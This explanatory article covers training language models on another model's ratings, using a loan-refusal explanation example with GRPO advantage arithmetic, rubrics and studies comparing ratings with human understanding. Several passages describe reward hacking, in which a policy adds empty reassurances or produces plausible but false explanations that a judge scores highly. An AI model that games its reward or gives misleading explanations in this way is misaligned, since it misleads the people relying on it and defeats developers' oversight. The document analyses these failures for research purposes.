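# Language-model ratings as a reinforcement learning reward, and whether they match human judgement of explainability

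## What it means to train a model on another model's ratings

Reinforcement learning scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. When the system is a language model, a second language model can provide the scores. Developers have trained chat assistants this way since 2022, mostly to make them more helpful and less harmful. A few research groups have applied the method to explanations, which are texts meant to help a reader understand why a model gave an answer or reached a decision.

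Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model turns one down and drafts two explanations. The first says only that the application did not meet the bank's lending criteria. The second says that debt repayments take 45% of the applicant's income, which is above the bank's limit of 40%. The bank's developers send both drafts to an API model, which they access over the network through its provider, so they can neither inspect its weights nor keep them from changing. They ask it to rate from 1 to 10 how well each draft makes the decision understandable. If it gives the vague draft a 3 and the specific one an 8, a training program adjusts the weights of the bank's model slightly to make specific explanations more likely and vague ones less likely. After thousands of rounds, the bank's model writes explanations that the API model rates highly. The ratings alone do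 not show whether refused applicants understand their refusals any better.

The bank's model is the *policy*, the model in training, treated as a rule for producing outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write it as π(y | x), the probability of producing response y to prompt x, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The *reward* r(x, y) is the number assigned to that response, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward. The API model is the *judge*, a language model that scores or compares the policy's outputs. A *reward model* is any model that supplies the reward. The term often refers to a network fitted to a large set of comparisons, but a general-purpose judge that answers a prompt with a rating can also supply the reward.

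In older uses of reinforcement learning, the reward was rarely in doubt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, which a thermometer can check. No instrument can measure whether an applicant has understood a refusal, so the bank's developers need a *proxy reward*, a score they can measure in place of the quality they want.

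### Four sources of reward

That score can come from people or from models, and the training program is nearly the same either way. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the main families of methods differ much more in what the reward means than in the algorithm that uses it.

Language-model training produces too many outputs for people to rate each one, though that would be the simplest source of reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training ran for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 outputs per step, over about 120 hours. Human raters would have had to supply more than a million ratings, or about 10,000 an hour.

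Developers therefore usually train a reward model on human judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns to give the preferred output in each pair the higher score, and it then scores everything the policy writes. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, but people can make all of them before the policy's training starts.

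In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, with a network learning from the comparisons and supplying the reward. Developers need the language model only to build the dataset, so they can afford to use even a large, expensive one.

The bank in the example does without the intermediate network. Its judge rates each new explanation during training, and that rating is the reward. Human judgement of the explanations enters only through the wording of the instruction and the judge's own training. Direct rating is therefore the simplest of these arrangements to set up, but the developers have no human verdicts on their own task unless they collect some.

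### Where AI feedback came from

This line of work began with human ratings. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert describes, humans scored an agent's actions one after another and a reward model learned from the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) then showed that agents could learn Atari games and simulated robot movement from people's choices between short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Laboratories began applying the technique to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT.

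In December of that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. Next, a model received pairs of answers and picked the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained with human labels for harm.

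A few months later, researchers dropped the intermediate network from some experiments. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (*Reward Design with Language Models*, 2023) gave GPT-3 a description or a few examples of what a user wanted and asked whether an agent's behaviour fitted. A yes gave the agent a reward of 1, and a no gave it 0. The tasks were small: splitting a sum of money, two-player matrix games and a simple negotiation. For the first two, the researchers lacked the resources to query GPT-3 continually, so they collected its answers in batches and reused them.

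In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained language models directly on a language model's ratings and had people evaluate the results. They first compared reward models trained on human preferences with reward models trained on AI preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy to the starting model 73% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, evaluators preferred them equally. On harmlessness, the AI-feedback policy did better, with 88% harmless responses against 76% for the human-feedback policy. The team then removed the reward model. They told a language model that it was an expert rater, asked it to score each summary from 1 to 10, and used the score as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of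 the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same language model's preferences.

### Why developers use it

The obvious attraction of using a model's ratings is their low price. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a preference label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a human, leaving out costs such as training annotators. The gap has since widened. Lambert's 2026 figures are less than a cent for an AI preference and a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, for a human one. If ratings cost the same as preferences, the million or so ratings in the run described above would cost roughly $12,000 or less from a model and over a million dollars from people.

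Speed is a more mixed benefit, because a judge makes the objective quicker to change but can slow down the training run. Bai and colleagues wanted to change an assistant's objective without collecting new human labels each time, and a judge allows that. If the bank decides that explanations should also tell applicants what they could do differently, its developers edit a sentence of the instruction and start again. But *AgentTune* (2026), a framework for training agents that use software tools, reserves its judge mainly for evaluation, on the ground that an API call for every output adds a lot of delay for a small gain in signal. A local judge can also take a lot of computing time. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), on training a model to ask questions that help verify claims, a run with a judge of 32 billion parameters took 240 GPU-hours. With a set of small scoring models, a tenth of that size in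 total, it took 48, plus 24 hours to train the scorers once, and accuracy on the main tests fell only from 86.3 to 85.8. In work on explanations, *Shaping Explanations* (2025) rejects a large judge as slow, expensive and biased towards long answers, and takes its reward from a small network that scores similarity of meaning.

Judges remain in use despite this because many tasks have no alternative. A program can check the answer to a sum, or run code against tests, and reward the policy accordingly, but it cannot check an explanation, an essay or a piece of advice in that way. Lambert describes how developers have tried since late 2024 to make rewards for such tasks more reliable with rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria that a judge applies to each output. A rubric makes the judge's task more definite, but the rating still depends on the judge's assessment of qualities such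 as clarity. Where no answer key exists, nobody can catch a mistaken rating by looking up the answer.

### The argument for using it on explainability

None of these advantages shows that the explanations improve. For that, the method relies on an argument with three premises.

1. People's ratings measure how good an explanation is.
2. The model's ratings agree with people's ratings.
3. The agreement holds for the outputs that training produces.

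Therefore training on the model's ratings yields explanations that serve people better.

Suppose that only the first premise is false. Applicants give high ratings to warm, reassuring explanations, even when these name the wrong reason for the refusal, and the judge reproduces those ratings perfectly throughout training. The bank ends up with a model that reassures people but misinforms them. Comparing the judge with human raters would not reveal the problem, because both give high ratings to the same misleading explanations. Explainability also has rival definitions, which may favour different texts. Bai and colleagues had met a real case of misdirected ratings in their earlier work with human feedback. Their assistant kept giving evasive answers, which they traced to crowdworkers rewarding evasion when a request was harmful. In a milder example, the summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment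 grew longer with training, and people tend to rate longer summaries higher. After a correction for length, the preference for the AI-feedback policy over the starting model fell from 71% to 59%.

If the second premise alone is false, people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, but the judge rates by some other standard. It might give its 8 to the draft with the most financial vocabulary, while applicants learn more from the plain one. Training then moves the policy towards the judge's standard from the first step. For summaries, the largest model that Lee and colleagues tried as a judge chose the same text as a human annotator 78% of the time, which they compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement among people. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, while the human figure is an estimate for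 the dataset. The smallest model agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Yet when that smallest model was the judge, its direct ratings produced summaries that people preferred 74% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. So training can help even when the judge doesn't agree closely with people. This is probably because the policy learns from many ratings, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas errors in the same direction add up. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has much noise and little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and much bias. If so, the direction of a judge's disagreements with people would matter at least as much as their number.

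The conclusion can also be true when the first two premises are both false. Constitutional AI did well partly because its judge, unlike the crowdworkers, did not prefer evasive answers. A judge that disagrees with human raters where they are wrong may train a better policy than one that copies them. But then agreement with people is no longer evidence that the judge is right, and the developers need some other evidence.

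That leaves the third premise. Developers can measure a judge's agreement with people only on texts that already exist, but training pushes the model to write new texts that score higher. Suppose the bank's judge matches human raters on every explanation the model wrote before training, and none of those explanations ended by assuring the reader that all relevant factors had been considered. During training the model happens to add such a sentence, the judge gives it an extra point that no applicant would give, and a few hundred steps later every explanation has one. Raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure is called *reward hacking*, and a judge can be vulnerable to it even if it passed every earlier comparison with people. Pan and colleagues explain that the model being trained moves into regions where the reward model has to extrapolate.

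Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" when the policy has moved away from the outputs the reward model was trained on. A directly prompted judge avoids this problem because it was not fitted to those outputs, but any measurement of its agreement with people was still made before the policy changed. A judge used through an API may also change. Lee and colleagues warned that others might not reproduce their results exactly, because the public versions of Google's models were subject to change.

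There is some evidence that agreement on fixed texts is a poor guide to what happens in training. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models for summaries, which matched held-out human preferences 77.9% and 74.2% of the time. In 59% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model. The team tested only one pair of policies this way and drew no general conclusion from the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a larger test, using a strong language model in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which reasoned before giving a score and some of which did not. On 738 fixed examples, the two types were fairly close in their agreement with the strong model. They differed in reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the judges that did not reason earned higher and higher scores from those judges,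 while their scores from the strong model began to fall.

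## How a rating becomes a training signal

Whether a judge's mistakes cancel out or build up depends on what the training program does with each rating. Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares the ratings of several outputs for the same prompt. In the bank's case, training reinforces an explanation only if the judge rates it above the average of the model's other explanations of the same refusal.

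### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of refused applications. For each application, the policy writes a group of explanations, which differ because the program picks each word at random according to the policy's probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used groups of 8, but four explanations are enough to show the arithmetic.

The program then sends each explanation to the judge, along with the application and a scoring instruction. In an instruction DeepSeek printed in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the judge proposes criteria and weights suited to the query, analyses the response step by step, and gives an integer from 1 to 10. The instruction defines 1 as meeting none of the criteria, 6 as meeting only some, and 10 as meeting them perfectly. Other instructions are much cruder. *Think with Extra-Image*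 (2026) describes a system that outlines farmland in images. A Qwen3-32B judge reads the system's written reasoning and returns a 1 if it finds the reasoning relevant to the problem, consistent with the answer and coherent.

Suppose the bank's judge gives the four explanations 7, 8, 8 and 9. GRPO turns each rating into an *advantage*, which measures how far the explanation stands above or below its group:

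A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the rating of explanation i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the four ratings. The mean is 8, so the differences are −1, 0, 0 and 1. *FairJudge* (2026) gives the standard deviation formula that divides by the full group size, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2/4, or about 0.71. The advantages are therefore about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would change the first and last advantages to about −1.22 and 1.22.

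The program now updates the policy to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the explanation rated 9 slightly more likely, and every token in the one rated 7 slightly less likely. The two explanations rated 8 have no effect. All the tokens in an explanation share one advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the sentences that raised the rating from the rest. If the top-rated explanation ends with an empty reassurance, that reassurance becomes more likely too.

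Two devices keep the policy from changing too fast or too far. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one update. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their judges with GRPO, they set the range at 20% down and 30% up. The KL penalty covers the whole of training. It grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Older methods subtract it from the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts it from the training objective, after the advantages have been worked out. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as

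π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π is the probability that the policy gives the token and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives it. The estimate is zero when the two agree, 0.19 when the policy has made the token twice as likely, and 1.40 when it has made it ten times as likely. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied this by 0.04, so even the tenfold change costs only 0.056, against an advantage of 1.41. The penalty is a light restraint at that setting, and some developers do without it. Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out because it did not improve their results.

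If the judge gives all four explanations an 8, every rating equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the bank gets no training signal from the four ratings. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups with identical ratings "silent" and describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

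Four 3s would give no training signal, just as four 8s would, and ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages as 7, 8, 8 and 9. A harsh judge can therefore train a policy as well as a generous one, provided it tells the outputs apart. This is why the order of ratings within a prompt matters when researchers measure agreement with people. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that multiplies a judge's score by the chance that a plan succeeds, and proves that if the judge scores every plan in a group the same, the order within the group depends on success alone. Explanations from one policy are often very similar, so a judge with a coarse scale may well give them all the same rating.

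### What one wrong point does

Judges sometimes give a point too many or too few. The table shows how this changes the advantages in a group of four.

| Ratings | Advantages | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8, 9 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | No error |
| 7, 8, 9, 9 | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | One of the 8s got a point too many |
| 7, 8, 8, 8 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | The 9 got a point too few |
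| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No error, no differences |
| 8, 8, 8, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | One of four equal explanations got a point too many |

In the second row, one middling explanation is reinforced as much as the best one, and the other now becomes less likely even though its rating has not changed. In the third row, the policy can no longer learn what made the best explanation better than the two 8s. The last row is the most troubling because the four explanations are equally good, yet the accidental 9 gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the deserved 9 in the first row.

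Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, worked out how often random errors turn an advantage the wrong way. They treated each rating as the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. For an output one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability of the correct sign is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G is the group size, and SNR is the variance of the true ratings divided by the variance of the errors. By the same reasoning, if the true ratings are 7, 8, 8 and 9 and the errors have a standard deviation of one point, the explanation that deserves the 9 gets a negative advantage about one time in eight. Errors of this kind mostly slow training down.

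The problem in the last row of the table comes from dividing by the standard deviation. This puts every group on the same scale, however small its differences, so in a group rated 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, the 8.1 also gets an advantage of 1.73. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the formula as one that "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced one remedy, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. The accidental 9 then gets an advantage of 0.75 and the deserved 9 gets 1.

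Experiments suggest that this matters most for the kind of reward a judge gives. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems, where an exact check gave a 0 or a 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training recommendation systems, reports a run that used the division with fractional rewards and broke down. The policy's divergence from its starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a control on length, went normally, and the paper treats the breakdown as a worst case.

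### Reading the score

A judge computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Suppose that, where the rating should appear, the bank's judge puts 0.2 on "7", 0.5 on "8" and 0.3 on "9". The simplest method takes the likeliest token and records an 8. The alternative is the expected score, which weights each possible rating by its probability:

0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.1

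If the judge puts 0.4 on "7", 0.5 on "8" and 0.1 on "9" for another explanation, the most likely rating is again 8, but the expected score is 7.7. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces many inconsistencies between judges' scores and their comparisons to the information lost by keeping only a single rating. GRPO learns from differences in reward, so the policy learns nothing from two explanations that both score 8, but it can learn from expected scores of 8.1 and 7.7. Liu, Yu and colleagues used expected scores on a scale from 0 to 9 for this reason.

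The extra detail in expected scores also seems to carry information about quality. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of answers with a known preference. The expected score, or its equivalent for comparisons, picked the preferred answer more accurately than the most likely token in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges rated each answer separately on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of one benchmark's pairs, and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35%. On these tied pairs, expected scores picked the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that expected scores usually did better, but no single scale was best for every judge and dataset.

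Asking the judge to reason before it rates removes much of this benefit. Once the judge has written out an argument, it tends to put nearly all its probability on the rating that the argument supports. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning first cut the average spread of GPT-4o's separate ratings from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with expected scores from 79.3% to 72.7%, although GPT-4o's hardly changed. Those tests used fixed answers. In the training runs of Liu, Yu and colleagues, however, scores from the judges that rated without reasoning kept rising while the strong model's fell. A developer who picked a judge for its accuracy on fixed pairs could therefore choose the worse one for training.

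### Ratings, comparisons and rubrics

The bank's judge rates one explanation at a time, but it could instead compare two and pick the better one. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried a version in which an output's reward is the share of the other outputs in its group that it beats. If the judge ranks four explanations consistently, the rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A judge that must always choose a winner will produce advantages of about this size even for four explanations of equal quality. Comparisons therefore ensure that every group produces a training signal, but that signal can come from arbitrary choices.

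Comparisons also take more computation than ratings. A group of G outputs needs G ratings but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position. A group of 8 needs 8 ratings or 28 comparisons (56 in both orders), and a group of 64 needs 64 ratings or 2,016 comparisons (4,032 in both orders). Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training on comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware, and they ran no larger experiments with comparisons.

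The extra calls do not always improve accuracy. On one of Wang and colleagues' two benchmarks, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 90.5% of the time when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it rated them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate ratings, scoring 79.3% compared with at most 76.8% when it saw both answers together. Wang and colleagues suspect that only a strong judge can make use of the second answer.

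A rubric splits the rating into smaller decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion k a weight w_k, positive for something the output should have and negative for something it should avoid. The judge answers g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and g_k = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|

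and always lies between 0 and 1. The bank might give a weight of 3 to naming a specific reason for the refusal, 2 to stating the applicant's figure and the bank's limit, 1 to suggesting what the applicant could change, and −2 to using unexplained jargon. An explanation that names the reason and both figures in plain words, but suggests nothing, scores (3 + 2 + 0 + 2)/8 = 0.875. The same explanation full of jargon scores 0.625. The vague draft, which said only that the application did not meet the lending criteria, still scores 0.25 because it contains no jargon.

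The weights determine which improvements the policy makes first, so it matters who sets them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing criteria on expert knowledge, giving correctness more weight than style, and wording each criterion so that a judge can check it in isolation. Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand takes a lot of work, so developers often have a model do it. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a model reads a query with four ranked answers and writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 3. The judge then checks each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one call, which takes less compute.

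Rubrics made a weak judge more accurate in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Giving an untuned Qwen3-14B judge a rubric written by their strong model raised its agreement with that model from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A fine-tuned version gained only two points. These results don't show that a rubric prevents reward hacking.

It is less clear whether a fixed rubric makes scores more consistent. Zheng and colleagues rewrote travel plans without changing their meaning and measured how much Gemini-3-Flash's scores varied. For plans that had to suit eight people, the variance was 1.57 with a single overall rating and 0.82 with a fixed rubric. For plans for two people, which are closer to an explanation written for one applicant, the variance was 0.45 with the overall rating and 0.70 with the rubric.

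A rubric also needs a judge that can apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical criteria. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of verdicts, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen3's errors were lenient. It credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37.1% of its verdicts and did the reverse in only 1.0%. GRPO cancels leniency that applies equally to a whole group, but not leniency towards particular kinds of text. Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak judges remain common partly because strong ones cost more to run. A developer can also train a smaller judge, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does, using the median verdict of several frontier models on each criterion.

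### Judges behind an API

Using a language model as the judge is now affordable for a modest training run. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash checked a small model's outputs against an average of 7.4 criteria each. With 32 prompts per step and 8 outputs per prompt, 50 steps produced 12,800 outputs, and the judge cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per output. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per step and 8 outputs per prompt in their longest runs, so 1,200 steps produced about 9.8 million outputs, which would have cost about $9,200 to judge at that rate. They instead ran their own judges, and the reasoning judges used 32 GPUs, as many as the training itself, for up to 120 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost up to about $7,700. The texts differed in length, so this comparison is rough, and neither option is clearly cheaper for a large run.

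The benefit of the $12 is harder to determine. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. GPT-5.4-mini also graded fresh outputs from the starting model and from the version saved at step 25, which had scored best of the ten versions checked during the run. The step-25 version scored higher, but the result was inconclusive.

Expected scores may be unavailable through an API, because some providers return no token probabilities and others return only a few. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that one commercial API gives the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for a scale from 1 to 10, or for a yes-or-no question, where the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They can miss part of the distribution on a scale from 0 to 100, such as the one that *Semantic Containment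 as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used with GPT-4o. A developer without probabilities can ask for the same rating several times and take the average. In the example with an expected score of 8.1, a single random draw has a standard deviation of 0.7. Averaging four draws halves the standard deviation but costs four times as much.

A language model can rate the same text differently on repeated requests, even when the developer has turned random sampling off. Zheng and colleagues used that setting and submitted identical travel plans five times to three judges. Gemini-3-Flash gave the same score every time. The variance of Qwen3.5-Plus's scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.67 across types of plan, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 0.26 to 1.77, the highest of which is a standard deviation of 1.3 points. When the wording changed but the content stayed the same, the variance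 of Gemini-3-Flash's scores reached 1.72. The bank's developers could therefore submit every explanation twice, get identical ratings, and still be training on differences that only reflect phrasing. These figures may overstate the problem for the bank, because weighing up the wishes of several travellers is probably harder to do consistently than rating one explanation.

The provider can also replace the judge in the middle of a run. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 as an update to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with better reasoning and shorter outputs. Since the update has its own name, a developer can keep using one version while it remains available. If a provider changes the model behind an existing name, the developer sees only the ratings. GRPO offers some protection, because a new version that rates everything a point lower leaves the advantages unchanged. If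 the new version ranks explanations differently, the policy is trained towards a different goal, and nobody can later repeat the run. Liu, Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as a benchmark judge because its clearer versioning made results more stable and reproducible. Rating a fixed set of explanations at intervals costs little and helps the developer notice a change.

Contracts can also limit the use of ratings for training. The large American providers have for years restricted the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and a rating is an output. A model that explains loan refusals hardly competes with a general assistant, but a company that trains a general-purpose model on millions of ratings would have to check whether the current terms allow it.

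### What developers report scoring

Several developers avoid these difficulties by using their own models as judges. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to open-ended questions during its own training. The developers combined several of its judgements by vote, and with six votes its accuracy on a benchmark for judges rose from 87.0% to 89.6%. By DeepSeek-V3.2, at the end of 2025, the judge had a separate rubric for each general prompt.

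DeepSeek still uses this approach in its 2026 models. According to the V4 model card, the developers train specialist models with GRPO and then merge them into one. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a number with a judge that writes out its assessment. This reduced the need for human annotation, though DeepSeek still needed data with rubrics.

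Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used a similar method for K2 in 2025. The developers have the model assess its own outputs on tasks that no program can check, and Kimi's page about the model gives a research report as an example. Nain (2025) explains in *Kimi K2* that the model compares outputs in pairs against several sets of rubrics. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which also deals with long research answers, a judge scores each answer against weighted criteria written for that question.

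All of these rewards measure the quality of an answer as a whole, although an answer may contain an explanation and a rubric may include clarity. The farmland system comes closer to rewarding an explanation, because its judge scores the written reasoning separately from the answer. But the judge checks only that the reasoning is coherent and fits the answer, so the system could pass with reasoning it made up to suit an answer it had reached in some other way.

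## What a rating of explainability could be measuring

The bank asks the judge to rate how well each explanation makes the decision understandable. An explanation might do that by seeming clear to applicants, by letting them work out what the model would decide in other cases, by helping them choose what to do next, or by giving the real reason for the decision. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others. The first premise of the argument for training on ratings is that people's ratings measure how good an explanation is, so it matters which quality a rating measures.

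### Four meanings and their tests

*Perceived quality* is how good an explanation seems to its readers. Researchers measure it by asking readers to score clarity, completeness or helpfulness, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines a closely related notion, satisfaction, as the degree to which users feel they understand the system.

*Inferability* is how well a reader can work out the model's decisions from the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two tests. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Both tests need care because an explanation that begins "We refused your application" gives the answer away, so Hase and Bansal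 had people predict outputs for inputs other than the ones explained.

*Decision usefulness* is how much an explanation improves the decisions people make with it. To measure it, researchers give people a choice that has a right answer and count how many choose correctly. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made decision usefulness the goal of training in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*.

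*Faithfulness* is whether the explanation states what actually produced the decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how logical and coherent an explanation seems, regardless of its accuracy. Testing faithfulness requires access to the model as well as the explanation. One simple test is to change only the factor that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes.

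### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of income and considers nothing else. An applicant earns $3,000 a month, spends $1,350 of it on repayments and has a credit history of 14 months. The applicant also has enough savings to clear a car loan that costs $300 a month, which would bring repayments down to 35% of income. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

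- Plain: "Your debt repayments take 45% of your income, and our limit is 40%."
- False: "Your credit history covers only 14 months, and we look for at least two years. Many people are in this position, and waiting a year before you reapply will help."
- Dense: "Declined: DSTI 0.45 exceeds cap of 0.40 (contractual debt service over net recurring income)."
- Vague: "Your application did not meet our lending criteria."

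The bank gives each explanation to a separate group of applicants, who rate it from 1 to 7. They then predict the model's decisions on ten other applications, half of which the model rejects. Finally, they say whether, in this applicant's place, they would pay off the car loan, which would get the application approved, or wait a year, which would not. The developers also rerun the model, once with lower repayments and once with a longer credit history. The results in the table are invented.

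| Explanation | Average rating | Correct predictions out of 10 | Would clear the car loan | Does changing the stated factor change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 9 | 90% | Yes |
| False | 7 | 5 | 10% | No |
| Dense | 3 | 6 | 55% | Yes |
| Vague | 2 | 5 | 50% | No factor stated |

The false explanation gets the highest rating because it is specific, friendly and ends with advice, and applicants can't check it against the model. It also does the most damage, because nearly all the applicants who read it waste a year, whereas those who read the vague one have to guess what to do. The dense explanation is as true as the plain one, but most applicants can't use it. A loan officer, who knows that DSTI is the ratio of debt service to income, might predict nine decisions out of ten from it. Unlike faithfulness, then, inferability and usefulness depend on the reader.

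If a judge reproduced these ratings exactly, GRPO would reinforce the false explanation most. Its advantage would be 1.21, compared with 0.73 for the plain explanation, −0.73 for the dense one and −1.21 for the vague one.

Replacing the ratings with a prediction test would not entirely solve the problem. If people with short credit histories usually have heavy debts too, readers of the false explanation will still predict most decisions correctly.

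Some evidence supports the false explanation's high rating. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, cites two studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. The dense explanation's low rating is less certain. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both people and language models rated explanations higher when they were longer and harder to read. Word count correlated with rating at 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. The harder texts in that study probably contained more detail, whereas the bank's dense explanation is short and full of jargon. But if difficult prose impresses applicants, training on their ratings could produce explanations that they rate highly but cannot use.

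### Do ratings predict what readers can work out?

Researchers often treat a feeling of understanding and a demonstrated ability as measures of the same thing. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, groups self-reported understanding and forward-simulation scores under "understanding". Several experiments have collected both kinds of measure from the same people.

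Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 trained undergraduates. The explanations were for models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did", and then predicted the model's output for an altered input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census data. Explanations that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

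Hase and Bansal note that they did not show that ratings and predictions are unrelated. The upper ends of those ranges would add up to a difference of roughly 20 points between a rating of 3 and a rating of 7, so the study does not rule out a useful relationship.

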